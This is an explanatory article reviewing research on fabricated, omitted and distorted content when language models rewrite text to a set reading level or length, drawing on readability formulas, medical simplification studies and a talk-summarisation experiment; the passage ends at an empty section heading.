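# Fabricated and lost content when language models rewrite text to a set reading level or length

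## What rewriting to a target asks of a model, and which errors it can produce

In constrained rewriting, a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) rewrites a text to a requested reading level, length, or both. For example, a user might paste in a leaflet, a contract or a research abstract and ask for a 100-word version that a twelve-year-old could read. The original text is the source, and the requested reading level or length is the target. A target is tighter the further it is from the source's own level or length, so third grade is a tighter target for a college-level abstract than tenth grade is.

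A rewrite can contain statements that have no basis in the source, and it can leave out things the reader needs. Both are failures of faithfulness, the agreement of a rewrite with its source. Faithfulness differs from truth. If a source gives the wrong dose of a medicine, a faithful rewrite repeats the error, and a model that corrects the dose without saying so produces a true statement that the source does not support.

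### Simplifying and shortening are different jobs

*Findings of the TSAR 2025 Shared Task on Readability-Controlled Text Simplification* (Alva-Manchego, Stodden and colleagues, 2025) defines simplification as rewriting a text to make it easier to read and understand while preserving its meaning. Summarising means keeping what matters most and leaving out the rest, and the wording can stay as hard as before. Many requests combine the two. A plain-language summary of a medical paper, for example, has to drop most of the paper and put what remains into everyday words, which researchers call lay summarisation. *An Architectural Advantage of the Instruction-Tuned LLM in Containing the Readability-Accuracy Tension* (Githinji, Melliou and colleagues, 2025) separates lay summarisation from simplification because shortening adds a trade-off between brevity and preserving the meaning.

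The usual measure of shortening is the compression ratio, the number of words in the rewrite divided by the number in the source. A 300-word source cut to 75 words gives a ratio of 0.25, and a ratio above 1 means that the rewrite is longer than the source. (Some papers divide the other way round, so it pays to check before comparing figures.)

When people simplify a text, the ratio can easily rise above 1, because explaining a hard term takes more words than using it. Githinji and colleagues compared experts' simplifications of biomedical abstracts with those of two models, Mistral-Small 3 24B and Qwen2.5 32B. The experts' versions averaged 1.09 times the length of the source, while the models' averaged 0.83 and 0.85, although the researchers had set out to test simplification without condensing. A text that comes back a sixth shorter when nobody asked for that is worth checking for missing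 content, but a low ratio does not prove that anything was lost, since plain wording can also be compact.

Shortening a text does not make it easier to read. Romoff, Brunette and colleagues (2025), in *The role of large language models in improving the readability*, asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and Copilot only to summarise each of 19 articles for spine patients. The articles averaged 1,269 words and a reading level a little above US ninth grade. All three models cut more than 1,000 words on average, leaving a fifth of the length or less. The reading level rose by about 1.6 grades for ChatGPT and Gemini and by 1.2 for Copilot, though the Copilot increase was statistically uncertain. The researchers suspect that the models used long technical words because the prompt named no audience. After two follow-up messages from a simulated patient who did not understand, the summaries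 were between 1.9 and 3.5 grades below the original articles.

### Who sets the targets

The best-known target comes from US health care. *Health literacy and patient safety*, the American Medical Association's manual for clinicians, advises writing patient materials at or below sixth-grade level, roughly the reading level of a child of eleven or twelve. It bases this on figures showing that the average American adult reads at about eighth-grade level and the average enrollee in Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, at fifth-grade level. For practices with many patients at risk of limited literacy, it recommends a level between third and fifth grade. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) puts the average adult at eighth or ninth grade and adds that half of all adults will have difficulty with a text written for the average reader. The spine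 articles that Romoff and colleagues tested missed the sixth-grade target by more than three grades, and closing gaps like that by hand is slow.

Lawmakers also set readability targets. Florida requires insurance policies to reach a minimum score on a readability formula. In the European Union, a directive in force since 28 June 2025 caps the difficulty of the information that banks give consumers at level B2. How much of a bank's paperwork the cap covers is disputed. In *The Understandability of Consumer Banking Disclosures under the EU Accessibility Act*, Tjon Akon (2025) argues that it applies only to information about the service itself, not to disclosures required by other EU laws. He expects courts and supervisors to influence how the cap is interpreted.

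The Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR) grades language proficiency in six levels: A1 (beginner), A2, B1, B2, C1 and C2 (mastery). Language teachers use it to match texts to learners, and researchers now use it to set targets for models. In *Analysing Zero-Shot Readability-Controlled Sentence Simplification* (2024), the task was to simplify English sentences from B2 or above to B1, A2 or A1. In the 2025 TSAR contest, run by Alva-Manchego and colleagues, twenty teams entered systems to simplify whole paragraphs from B2 or C1 to B1 or A2. Most of the teams used language models.

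### How a text gets a grade

Two formulas dominate in English, and both need only a count of words, sentences and syllables. Rudolf Flesch, a campaigner for plain English, devised the older one:

Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Higher scores mean easier text. Scores of 60 to 70 correspond to plain English for readers aged about 13 to 15, and scores above 90 correspond to text an average 11-year-old can follow.

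The other formula gives a US school grade directly, so a lower score means an easier text:

Flesch-Kincaid grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues derived the constants in the Flesch-Kincaid grade formula from tests of 531 enlisted US Navy personnel. In *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (1975), they describe giving the sailors a standard reading test and then asking them to fill the gaps in passages from Navy training manuals with every fifth word removed. Each passage received the grade at which half the readers could fill in at least 35 percent of the gaps. The researchers then fitted an equation that predicts this grade from sentence length and syllable count. The 18 passages ranged from about grade 5.5 to grade 16.3, so a score of 2 or 3 is well below the range tested. The researchers also say that such formulas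 are accurate only to within one grade.

The formula has only two inputs, so the grade can be lowered only by shortening the sentences or the words. Kincaid and colleagues noted that anyone can manipulate the sentence count by cutting a sentence in two. The formula does not measure meaning. The American Medical Association manual illustrates this with a row of x's, broken up by spaces and full stops, for which the formula still produces a reading level. According to AHRQ's guidance, a bad score is a warning sign, but a good score does not guarantee that people will understand the text.

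The formulas are also poor predictors of what readers find easy, at least for science writing. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025) compared eight formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of ten scientific papers. Flesch-Kincaid, the most popular measure in the research papers they surveyed, had a correlation of 0.16 with the human ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The best formula, which is based on how familiar the words are, reached 0.37, and the best of five language models reached 0.56. Readers gave one summary, about a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome, 4.05 out of 5 for ease, while most of the formulas placed it at college level or higher. The summary helps readers by explaining the syndrome as "a very serious lung disease", but the long medical name still counts against its score. The sample of summaries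 is small, but one would expect this result from measures that only count features of the text.

CEFR levels have no such formula, so a reported level can be either a teacher's judgement or a program's estimate. Alva-Manchego and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on texts with known CEFR levels. On simplifications that English teachers had written for A2 or B1, its estimates typically differed from the teachers' intended level by 0.6 of a level.

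### The kinds of error

An invented example is enough to show what can go wrong. Neither the drug nor the trial exists.

> **Source:** In a trial of 1,204 adults with hypertension, the drug lowered systolic pressure by 4 mmHg more than placebo over 12 weeks; its effect on strokes was not studied.
>
> **Rewrite A:** The drug lowered blood pressure more than a dummy pill did. The study did not check if it prevents strokes.
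>
> **Rewrite B:** The drug lowers blood pressure. This helps prevent strokes.

| Term | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported content | Anything in the rewrite that the source neither states nor implies, whether or not it is true | "This helps prevent strokes" (B) |
| Fabricated content | Unsupported content that the model made up and that is false or has no basis | The same sentence, since the trial did not look at strokes |
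| Elaboration | An explanation or definition added to help the reader, unsupported by the source but possibly true and useful | "A dummy pill looks like the real one but has no drug in it", if A included it |
| Omission | Source content that is missing from the rewrite | The size of the effect, 4 mmHg (A and B) |
| Distortion | Source content that is kept but changed in meaning | "The drug lowers blood pressure" (B), which turns the result of one trial into a general fact |

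Rewrite A omits the number of participants, the fact that they all had hypertension, the size of the effect and the length of the trial. A reader who only wants to know what the trial was about doesn't need these details, but one deciding whether to take the drug probably does. A strict checker might also object that "systolic pressure", the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading, has become "blood pressure", though most people would accept that change. Changing "placebo" to "dummy pill" is not an error. *Med-EASi* (2023), a collection of medical texts paired with simpler versions, classifies the substitution of a simpler term for a harder one as "replacement".

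Rewrite B is worse because of its second sentence. A claim about strokes replaces the source's warning that nobody studied them, so the sentence both omits and fabricates content. The error is easy to miss because high blood pressure is a well-known cause of strokes, and the sentence will seem natural to a reader who knows this. But the claim is about this drug, and the trial offers no evidence either way about the drug's effect on strokes.

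Some of what a rewrite adds is useful. *Elaborative Simplification* (2020) named the practice of adding explanations while simplifying, and cites earlier research in which language learners and other readers benefited from them. Wu, Sheffield and colleagues (2023), in *Elaborative Simplification as Implicit Questions Under Discussion*, collected about 1,300 such additions and treated each as the answer to a question the text raises implicitly. For rewrite A, the question would be "What is a dummy pill?" Adding the answer from the table would take A from 20 words to 34, more than the 29-word source. A rule against all unsupported content would forbid both this explanation and the sentence about strokes, while a rule allowing any addition that looks helpful would permit both. Formal annotation schemes make finer distinctions. Evaluators who want numerical scores split the texts into claims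 that they can check individually, then calculate the share of the rewrite's claims that the source supports (claim precision) and the share of the source's claims that survive in the rewrite (claim recall).

People also add and drop content when they simplify text. The American Medical Association manual prints two handouts on strep throat, a long one as an example to avoid and a short one as an example to follow. The long handout has 274 words at a tenth-grade level, and the short one has 43 words at a sixth-grade level. If the short handout is treated as a rewrite of the long one, the compression ratio is 0.16. The short handout adds an instruction to take the pills "2 times each day" and omits the note that patients allergic to penicillin can take another medicine. A clinician who adds a dosing schedule can check the prescription, but a model given only the long handout would have to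 guess.

### What the formulas make of the two rewrites

Rewrite A has 20 words, 2 sentences and 25 syllables. Rewrite B has 9 words, 2 sentences and 12 syllables. The grade formula then gives:

A: 0.39 × 10 + 11.8 × 1.25 − 15.59 = 3.1

B: 0.39 × 4.5 + 11.8 × 1.33 − 15.59 = 1.9

| | Compression ratio | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Flesch Reading Ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite A | 0.69 | 3.1 | 90.9 |
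| Rewrite B | 0.31 | 1.9 | 89.5 |

Rewrite B, which contains the invented claim, gets the better grade. Its sentences are less than half as long as A's, which outweighs its slightly longer words. Reading Ease gives more weight to syllables and rates A as easier by a point and a half. Neither difference is very reliable, because both grades are lower than any in the Navy passages, and replacing the full stop in the middle of A with a semicolon would raise its grade from 3.1 to 7.0.

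Both rewrites score well below the sixth-grade limit, so a clinic that checked only the grade would accept either, and a program that picked the lowest-scoring draft would pick B. To rank the systems in their contest, Alva-Manchego and colleagues based half of each system's score on closeness to the requested reading level and the other half on similarity in meaning to the source and to the teachers' own simplifications.

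## A worked experiment: one summary rewritten for lay readers, for experts and to shorter lengths

In *What Is That Talk About?*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) asked for summaries in a lay style, in an expert style and at shorter lengths. They concluded that hallucination (content that a model invents) is "further amplified when imposing constraints on readability and length". The experiment has some useful results, but its scores measure reading ease, length and word overlap, not fabrication. The evidence about fabrication comes from a few versions of the summary of a single talk.

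### The talks and the two methods

The researchers built VISTA, a collection of 18,599 recorded talks from AI conferences, each paired with the abstract of the paper it presented. A talk lasts just under seven minutes on average, and an abstract has about 193 tokens (words or smaller pieces of text) in seven sentences. A model has to watch a talk and write a summary that resembles the human-written abstract, called the reference. The researchers set aside 1,859 of the talks for testing.

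One of the two systems in the experiment was the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1, which the paper calls GPT-o1. It had no training on these talks. After GPT-o1 wrote a summary, the researchers prompted it to rewrite that summary in a more lay or more expert style, or to shorten it by about 10, 30 or 60 percent. When asking for a shorter version, they also told it to keep the key points and remove less critical details. They did not specify a school grade or CEFR level in the style prompt.

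The other system generates a summary from a list of questions. Liu and colleagues built it from two copies of mPLUG-Owl3, an open model that accepts video as well as text. They trained one copy to generate the questions that a summary should answer from a video of the talk. They trained the other to answer those questions in order, using the same video, with roughly one sentence for each. The training questions came from GPT-o1, which received each sentence of an abstract and the sentences before it, and generated a question that the sentence would answer. Wu, Sheffield and colleagues applied the same idea to simplified texts.

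The researchers changed the style or length of this planned model's summary by editing the questions. They either had GPT-o1 reword them in a more lay or more expert style, or deleted 10, 30 or 60 percent of them. The summary-writing copy then used the talk again to answer the edited questions.

So only GPT-o1 was doing constrained rewriting, because the planned model wrote a new summary from the original talk each time. The rewriting prompts printed in the paper contain the summary and the instruction, but not the talk. Unless the video was still in the conversation, GPT-o1 could not check its first summary against the talk and correct mistakes. This difference in input could by itself explain any difference in accuracy between the two systems, whether or not planning helps.

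### How far each system moved

The first table gives the results for style. Reading ease is the Flesch score (higher is easier).

| Version | GPT-o1: reading ease | GPT-o1: ROUGE-2 | Planned model: reading ease | Planned model: ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 26.37 | 5.69 | 30.62 | 13.74 |
| Lay | 28.94 | 4.26 | 35.17 | 13.38 |
| Expert | 24.33 | 4.13 | 23.54 | 13.24 |

Both systems moved reading ease in the right direction, and the planned model moved it further. Its lay summaries gained 4.55 points, against 2.57 for GPT-o1, and its expert summaries lost 7.08 points, against 2.04. But the lay summaries of these technical talks became only slightly less technical. Even the best lay score is 25 points below 60, roughly where plain English starts. A sixth-grade leaflet would have to meet a much stricter target, which neither system came close to.

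For length, the percentages in brackets show how much shorter each version was than the same system's unshortened summary.

| Cut requested | GPT-o1: tokens | GPT-o1: ROUGE-2 | Planned model: tokens | Planned model: ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 267.32 | 5.69 | 202.39 | 13.74 |
| 10% | 220.49 (18%) | 4.32 | 178.47 (12%) | 11.05 |
| 30% | 192.42 (28%) | 3.17 | 137.72 (32%) | 10.41 |
| 60% | 185.28 (31%) | 2.98 | 100.32 (50%) | 8.01 |

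These lengths are the experiment's most solid result because counting tokens requires no judgement. GPT-o1 cut 28 percent when asked to cut 30, but only 31 percent when asked to cut 60. Deleting questions from the plan worked better, although the plan-based model also missed the largest cut by ten percentage points. Both results concern one older model and one wording of the prompt, but they show that, in this setting, editing a plan gave the researchers more control over length and style than asking for a rewrite.

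### Why the overlap score falls

ROUGE-2 compares a summary with the reference by counting the pairs of neighbouring words that they share. The version used here balances two shares, the matching pairs as a share of the summary and as a share of the reference:

ROUGE-2 = 2 × shared pairs ÷ (pairs in the summary + pairs in the reference)

The researchers report the score as a percentage. An unshortened summary by the planned model has about 201 pairs and a reference about 192. If they share 27, the score is 54 ÷ 393, or 13.7, which matches the table. Deleting half of the summary at random, to cut it to 100 tokens, would also remove about half the shared pairs. The reference would stay the same length, so the score would drop to about 9. The planned model scored 8.01 after the largest cut, so deletion alone would produce most of the fall.

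The same estimate for GPT-o1 gives about 4.8 after its 31 percent cut, but its actual score was 2.98. Rewording may explain much of the difference. GPT-o1 also lost about 1.5 points in the lay and expert versions, where a shorter text wasn't requested, and any synonym it chose could break up a matching pair. This is rough arithmetic on averages, but it shows that the scores could fall this far without any invented claims.

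There is also direct evidence that length affects such scores even when no content can be invented. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) tests summaries that just copy the opening words of a text. Copying about 18 words instead of 8 raised ROUGE-1, the version that counts single words, by 4.2 points. The paper recommends comparing systems only when their outputs have similar lengths.

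ROUGE-2 also doesn't separate true statements from false ones. According to one of the VISTA abstracts, a statistical method called data splitting weakens a test. The false sentence "Data splitting improves test power" shares two of its four word pairs with that abstract, "data splitting" and "test power". The true sentence "Splitting the sample makes the test weaker" shares one of its six.

### The missing faithfulness scores

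Liu and colleagues measured faithfulness only for the summaries before anyone changed their style or length. They used FactVC, an automatic 0-to-100 score of how well a text agrees with a video. GPT-o1 scored 51.36, the planned model 75.41 and the human abstracts 88.54.

Training accounts for most of the gap between the two systems. mPLUG-Owl3 scored 71.94 after training on the talks without question plans, so the plans added about three and a half points. When the researchers trained only the copy that writes the questions, the model with plans scored 47.37, below GPT-o1's score.

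Three graduate students scored the summaries of 50 talks and also preferred the planned model's, judging them significantly more faithful than the other models' summaries. They ranked GPT-o1 worst 63.2 percent of the time. This is reasonable evidence about first summaries, but it doesn't show whether rewriting them to a set reading level or length adds errors. Testing that would require scoring the lay, expert and shortened versions in the same way and comparing them with the first summaries, and the researchers report no such scores.

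In a separate test, Liu and colleagues trained versions of the planned model on plans with only three questions, although the average abstract has seven sentences. FactVC fell to 71.26 when the questions covered the first three sentences of the abstract, and to about 64 when they covered the last three or a random three. This hints that a plan with fewer questions makes summaries less faithful, even in the system that is supposed to resist the problem. But the training itself differed between these versions, and the researchers do not report summary lengths, so the test comes a little closer but is still a poor substitute for one with a length limit.

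Scores for the lay versions would have needed careful interpretation in any case. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) warn that automatic consistency measures often mistake useful additions for hallucinations, in *Explanatory Summarization with Discourse-Driven Planning*, a paper by some of the same researchers. In one collection of biomedical papers, explanations made up 19 percent of the sentences in lay summaries and 6 percent in expert ones. A lay version could therefore lose points for an explanation that helps its readers.

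### One talk in several versions

The experiment uses a single talk, picked at random from the test set. The talk is about a method for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same process, from *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (Kübler, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020). Such a test computes a number from the data and reports a difference if the number is above a threshold. Statisticians choose the threshold to keep false alarms below a set rate.

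The test also has settings, called hyperparameters, that researchers must choose. If they choose the settings that work best on their data and then run the test on the same data, the usual threshold no longer keeps false alarms under control. The common solution is data splitting, or choosing the settings on one part of the data and testing on the rest. This leaves less data for the test and so reduces its power, the chance of detecting a real difference. Kübler and colleagues use all the data for both steps and correct the threshold to account for the reuse.

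GPT-o1's summary of the talk, and two separate rewrites of that summary, describe data splitting as follows:

| Version by GPT-o1 | Words in the whole summary | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| First summary | 51 | "This splitting helps control test thresholds" |
| Lay rewrite | 48 | "This data splitting ensures proper test thresholds" |
| Rewrite with a 30% cut requested | 28 | "which controls thresholds" |

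Liu and colleagues call the first wording a hallucination. Data splitting, they explain, gives a tractable null distribution (a manageable description of the results to expect when there is no real difference) but does not explicitly control thresholds. This seems harsh. Kübler and colleagues write that splitting in principle leads to the correct false-alarm rate, and they show why. Let τ be the number that the test computes, t the usual threshold, A the choice of settings and H₀ the case in which there is no real difference. If the settings come from a separate part of the data, then

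P(τ > t | A, H₀) = P(τ > t | H₀)

The choice of settings does not change the chance of a false alarm, so the usual threshold still works. Splitting controls the rate of false alarms. GPT-o1's sentence expresses this loosely, but it is hardly an invention.

The error was there before GPT-o1 was given any target to meet. The rewrites strengthened the wording from "helps control" to "ensures" and "controls". This distorts the summary that GPT-o1 had to rewrite, although "ensures proper test thresholds" arguably reflects Kübler and colleagues' paper more accurately than the original wording did.

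The 28-word version contains no details that weren't in the 51-word one, so it doesn't fit Liu and colleagues' explanation either. They suggest that GPT-o1 sometimes hallucinates missing details to make up for what it has cut.

The lay rewrite is a weak test of a reading-level target because it is hardly a lay text. It replaces "tune" with "adjust" and "parts" with "portions" but keeps "kernel-based" and "hyperparameters". The average sentence grew from about 13 words to 16. Counted by hand, its reading ease is about 41, slightly worse than the first summary's 43. The accompanying discussion is confusing because it attributes the fabrication to having to produce "more complex outputs" but cites the example that was meant to be easier.

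The talk is also an unusual case to generalise from, because GPT-o1's first summary of it has 51 words, at most a quarter of the model's average summary length.

The planned model, which the researchers recommend, produced the clearest new error in the lay examples. Its unchanged summary correctly states that the new method "addresses dependencies introduced by learning". The lay version changed this to "eliminating dependencies", which is wrong because the method leaves the dependence in place and corrects for it. Liu and colleagues evidently meant to mark the phrase as a hallucination, since a misprinted command for red text appears in front of it.

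The planned model's printed summary for the expert style is identical to its unchanged one, so it cannot show how well the model writes in a harder style. In the shortened example, deleting the question "What is the key idea behind the proposed approach?" also removed the main point, that the method avoids data splitting. GPT-o1's much shorter version includes it. With a question plan, whoever deletes the questions decides what the reader will miss.

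### How an inherited error gets firmer

A larger study also found that models tend to make claims sound more certain, so the change from "helps control" to "ensures" may not be an accident of this one summary. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. A judge model then decided which sentence in each pair sounded more certain, without knowing which was the original. Most of the models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

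Grading certainty is subjective, and the people who checked a sample of the pairs often disagreed with one another. Even so, the judge model's verdicts correlated more strongly with the average human opinion (0.47) than a typical single annotator's did (0.34).

Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. When Belem and colleagues had Claude 4.5 (H) paraphrase radiology sentences, the paraphrase was more certain than the original in 20 percent of cases after one round and 40 percent after five. With scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first round. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes a similar build-up of small changes, mainly in texts that models translated back and forth between languages, which is a different task from rewriting to a set reading level or length.

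If the prompt contains only the latest version, the model cannot check whether "ensures" was originally "may help". Including the source at least makes that check possible. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) includes a newer prompt for summarising the VISTA talks. The prompt supplies both the video and a transcript, and forbids any conclusion that appears in neither.

Writing for lay readers may not be what makes the wording firmer. Belem and colleagues asked the models to paraphrase some radiology sentences and to simplify others for patients. Four of the five models changed the level of certainty less often when simplifying than when paraphrasing. For GPT-5.4-nano, the rate was 12.5 percent when simplifying and 25.8 percent when paraphrasing. The fifth model, Gemini 3.1, changed it slightly more often when simplifying.

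## Setting a reading level: what happens to accuracy as the target gets easier

Nobody scored the lay versions in the VISTA experiment for faithfulness, so the experiment can't show whether asking for easier text makes a rewrite less accurate. Several other groups have studied this, nearly all with medical text. Some found more errors at easier levels, and others found no clear difference. But they counted different kinds of error, and two groups tested text that models wrote from memory, without a source text.

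### A model trained to avoid jargon

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, publishes technical abstracts and plain-language summaries of its reviews. In *Paragraph-level Simplification of Medical Texts* (2021), Devaraj, Wallace and colleagues used 4,459 such pairs to train and test BART, a small language model that has to learn each task from examples. BART kept too many technical words, so the researchers changed the training to discourage them.

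They first trained a simple classifier to tell abstracts from plain-language summaries, and listed the words that it associated with abstracts. BART's training then had to minimise the sum of two parts:

total loss = ordinary loss + α × jargon penalty

The ordinary loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the words of the human-written summary. The jargon penalty applies whenever the model's most likely next word is on the list. It equals −w × log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that word, and w is larger for words more typical of abstracts. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 more than triples the penalty. The penalty weight, α, sets how much avoiding jargon matters compared with matching the human summary. Devaraj and colleagues tried values up to a million and used 100 for their main results.

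At that setting, the average Flesch-Kincaid grade was 12.0, compared with 13.4 without the penalty and 14.4 for the abstracts. The output also shrank from 228 tokens to 164, while the abstracts averaged 492.

The researchers read the output for 40 abstracts picked at random from the test set. With a higher α, the text was shorter and more readable but kept less of the information. Hallucinations, misspellings and repetition also became more likely, and at an α of 1,000 or more the text was much less coherent. The researchers reported impressions without counts, so we can't tell how quickly the errors increased.

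Both the omissions and the inventions came from the training. The words with the heaviest penalties included "0", "%", "95" and "CI" (confidence interval), so the penalty taught the model to leave out statistics. The most common invention was a sentence giving the month and year up to which the evidence was current. Human-written summaries often include this date but the abstracts don't, so the model learned to add one whether or not it had a basis for it. It did this at every setting, especially when α was high.

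A chatbot asked to rewrite a text at a given reading level has not had this training, so the result does not directly apply to it. A higher α also changed both reading level and length, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Radiology reports at seventeen reading levels

Naidu, Muthyala and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication*, reviewed 49 studies and reported that simplified radiology reports stay accurate only down to about an eleventh-grade reading level. That figure comes from a single study, *The ethics of simplification* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025). If it holds, reports simplified to the sixth-grade target would not stay accurate.

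Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024 version) rewrite each of 500 CT and MRI reports from one hospital at every grade level from 1 to 17. The study is well suited to testing how accuracy changes as the target gets easier because it rewrites the same sources to many levels. A one-line prompt asked the model to transform the report to the given grade. The model followed the request fairly well, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 between the requested and measured grades.

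Ten radiologists then each scored the rewrites of ten of their own reports, 100 reports in all. They rated meaning, word choice and grammar out of five points each, and the researchers counted a rewrite as accurate if it scored at least 13 of the 15 points. At grade 13, close to the average level of the original reports, 97 percent of the rewrites passed. At grade 10, 89 percent passed, which was the first statistically significant drop as the target grade fell, so the researchers named grade 11 as the lowest level that preserves accuracy. At grade 7, only 68 percent passed.

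Grade 11 is therefore the last level before the difference became large enough to detect in 100 reports, and a bigger sample might have put the limit at a higher grade. When the researchers compared the scores rather than the share of rewrites scoring above 13, grade 12 was already significantly worse than grade 13. The total score also mixes accuracy with style, so a radiologist who dislikes "squished bone" as a description of a fracture can take off points even if the patient would understand it correctly.

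The researchers found that 20 of the 100 grade 7 rewrites could lead to different care, such as a missed follow-up or another treatment. Eight of these used a term that was too general, seven left out crucial information and seven changed the meaning, with some overlap. In one case, the original report described a new spot in the liver and recommended another scan to check whether it was cancer that had spread. The rewrite mentioned "a new bump in part 3 of your liver" and the need for more pictures, but not the possibility of cancer.

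These errors are omissions and distortions. The radiologists had no category for content the model added, and one printed example suggests this matters. The source describes a "posterior subluxation" (a partial dislocation) in the neck, which becomes a "minor misalignment" in the grade 13 version, though the source doesn't describe it as minor. The word may be a loose attempt to explain the term, but it could reassure a patient who also has a broken vertebra, and the radiologist gave this version full marks. In the grade 7 version of the same report, an overgrowth of soft tissue becomes "extra bone growth". Lee and colleagues point out that this sentence loses the specific diagnosis, but they don't mention the change from soft tissue to bone.

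The study provides good evidence that GPT-4 Turbo lost and distorted more content as the target reading level got easier, but no evidence about fabrication.

Other studies in Naidu and colleagues' review did look for added content, but each used only one kind of rewrite, so none can show a trend across reading levels. In reports on knees, feet and ankles, between 2 and 7 percent of simplified versions contained hallucinations or distorted qualifiers. In the only randomised trial, staff had to edit 80 percent of the summaries substantially to remove speculative or overconfident statements. Differences between models are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The trial's staff were preparing summaries for real patients and probably applied a stricter standard.

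### Patient leaflets at fifth grade

Leaflets are easier material than radiology reports because they are already written for patients. In *Enhancing the Readability of Online Patient Education Materials Using Large Language Models*, Will, Gupta and colleagues (2025) took 60 leaflets on heart disease, cancer and stroke from the websites of three American health charities. They pasted each one into the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4), Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the instruction "Translate to a fifth-grade reading level".

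The original texts averaged a grade 10.1 reading level. ChatGPT lowered this to 7.6, Gemini to 6.6 and Claude to 5.6. The researchers found no inaccurate rewrites by ChatGPT and two each by Gemini and Claude. They note that the models that simplified most were also the least accurate, but a difference between zero and two in 60 could easily be chance.

One of Claude's inaccuracies contradicted the original leaflet, which said of small growths in the milk ducts that "sometimes they can be painful". Claude wrote that they "won't hurt you". Other inaccuracies came from replacing exact terms with everyday ones that changed the meaning. A leaflet advised stroke patients to practise moving in the bathroom with their therapist first, and Claude changed the therapist to "your helper", who could be a relative with no training. Gemini turned mitral valve stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, into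 "a sticky valve".

The true number of errors may be higher. Two team members without clinical roles compared each rewrite with its original, and a physician checked only the texts that at least one of them had marked. The team counted a text as inaccurate only if it changed or misrepresented the original message, and kept no separate count of omissions. The rewrites were much shorter than the originals, although the prompt did not mention length. Claude's versions averaged 26 percent of the original length for the cancer leaflets, 37 percent for heart disease and 56 percent for stroke. A rewrite a quarter as long as its source has almost certainly lost some content, possibly including information a patient needed.

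### Text written from memory at a set level

Two studies of eye conditions are often relevant to deciding whether to ask a model for easier text, but neither tests rewriting. The models had no source text, so the raters judged their output against medical knowledge.

In *Ability of Large Language Models to Answer Patients' Questions*, Cohen, Tailor and colleagues (2026) asked three models for two paragraphs of patient information on each of ten uncommon retinal conditions. They made each request once without specifying a reading level and once asking for a seventh-grade level. Three retina surgeons rated the texts from 1 to 5 for accuracy and completeness.

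| Model | Average grade level | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 15.1 → 10.3 | 4.70 → 4.60 | 4.15 → 4.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.8 → 7.9 | 4.85 → 4.55 | 4.15 → 4.00 |
| Copilot | 14.6 → 10.8 | 4.30 → 4.10 | 3.95 → 3.80 |

*In each cell, the first figure is for no requested level and the second for seventh grade. The paper's text gives Copilot's second accuracy score as 4.20.*

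The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy or completeness, and concluded that the models made the text easier without compromising accuracy. Ten conditions are too few to support that conclusion. All six averages fell, and accuracy fell most for Gemini, the model that came closest to a seventh-grade level. The pattern could be chance, but we would also expect it in a small study if easier targets did some harm.

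The omission the surgeons named most often in the seventh-grade texts was long-term surveillance, the regular check-ups that patients need for years afterwards. The easier target may not be the cause, because the surgeons also noted missing information about long-term monitoring in several of the texts with no requested level. Cohen and colleagues do not give counts for either set, so the rates can't be compared. The surgeons complained much less about jargon in the easier versions.

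The other study is larger and uses newer models. Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, collected 400 questions that people had posted under eye-care videos on YouTube. They wanted each answer to match the reading level of its question, using three bands based on Flesch Reading Ease. Four models answered every question, first with no instruction about reading level. In one of the other conditions, a program calculated the question's level and the prompt specified that level for the answer. In another, the prompt contained the readability formula and the model had to work out the level itself.

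Two language models judged each answer against a reference that an ophthalmologist had prepared, and a third settled disagreements. The ophthalmologist checked 640 answers and agreed with the judge models' verdict on accuracy for 89.5 percent of them.

| Model | Accurate, no level requested | Accurate, level calculated for the model | Accurate, model applies the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 100% | 99.75% | 99.5% |
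| Gemini 3 | 98.75% | 98.25% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97% | 95.75% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 90% | 85.5% | 83.75% |

For the three large commercial models, accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount between prompts. GPT-OSS-20b, a much smaller open model, gave 40 inaccurate answers out of 400 with no level requested and 65 when it had to apply the formula, the only significant drop in accuracy within a model. Part of that drop may have come from the extra calculation the formula prompt required before answering. When the level was calculated in advance, the drop was smaller and not significant.

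These averages probably understate the effect of an easy target, since only 160 of the 400 questions were in the easiest band and 113 called for difficult text. Bulla and colleagues found slightly lower accuracy when the target was easier. The difference was minimal in the strongest models and clearer in GPT-OSS-20b, and in Claude when the program calculated the level. However, GPT-OSS-20b was also less accurate on the easily worded questions when no reading level was set, so those questions may have been harder for it to answer.

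The judges counted an answer as accurate if everything in it was correct, even if it left out details from the reference. A separate completeness score, from 1 to 3, measured whether the answer addressed each of the person's medical questions. This score fell slightly for all four models when the program calculated the level, for example from 2.91 to 2.80 for GPT 5.2. The judge models and the ophthalmologist agreed only moderately about completeness, so a difference of this size is weak evidence of omission.

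### How models compare with human simplifiers

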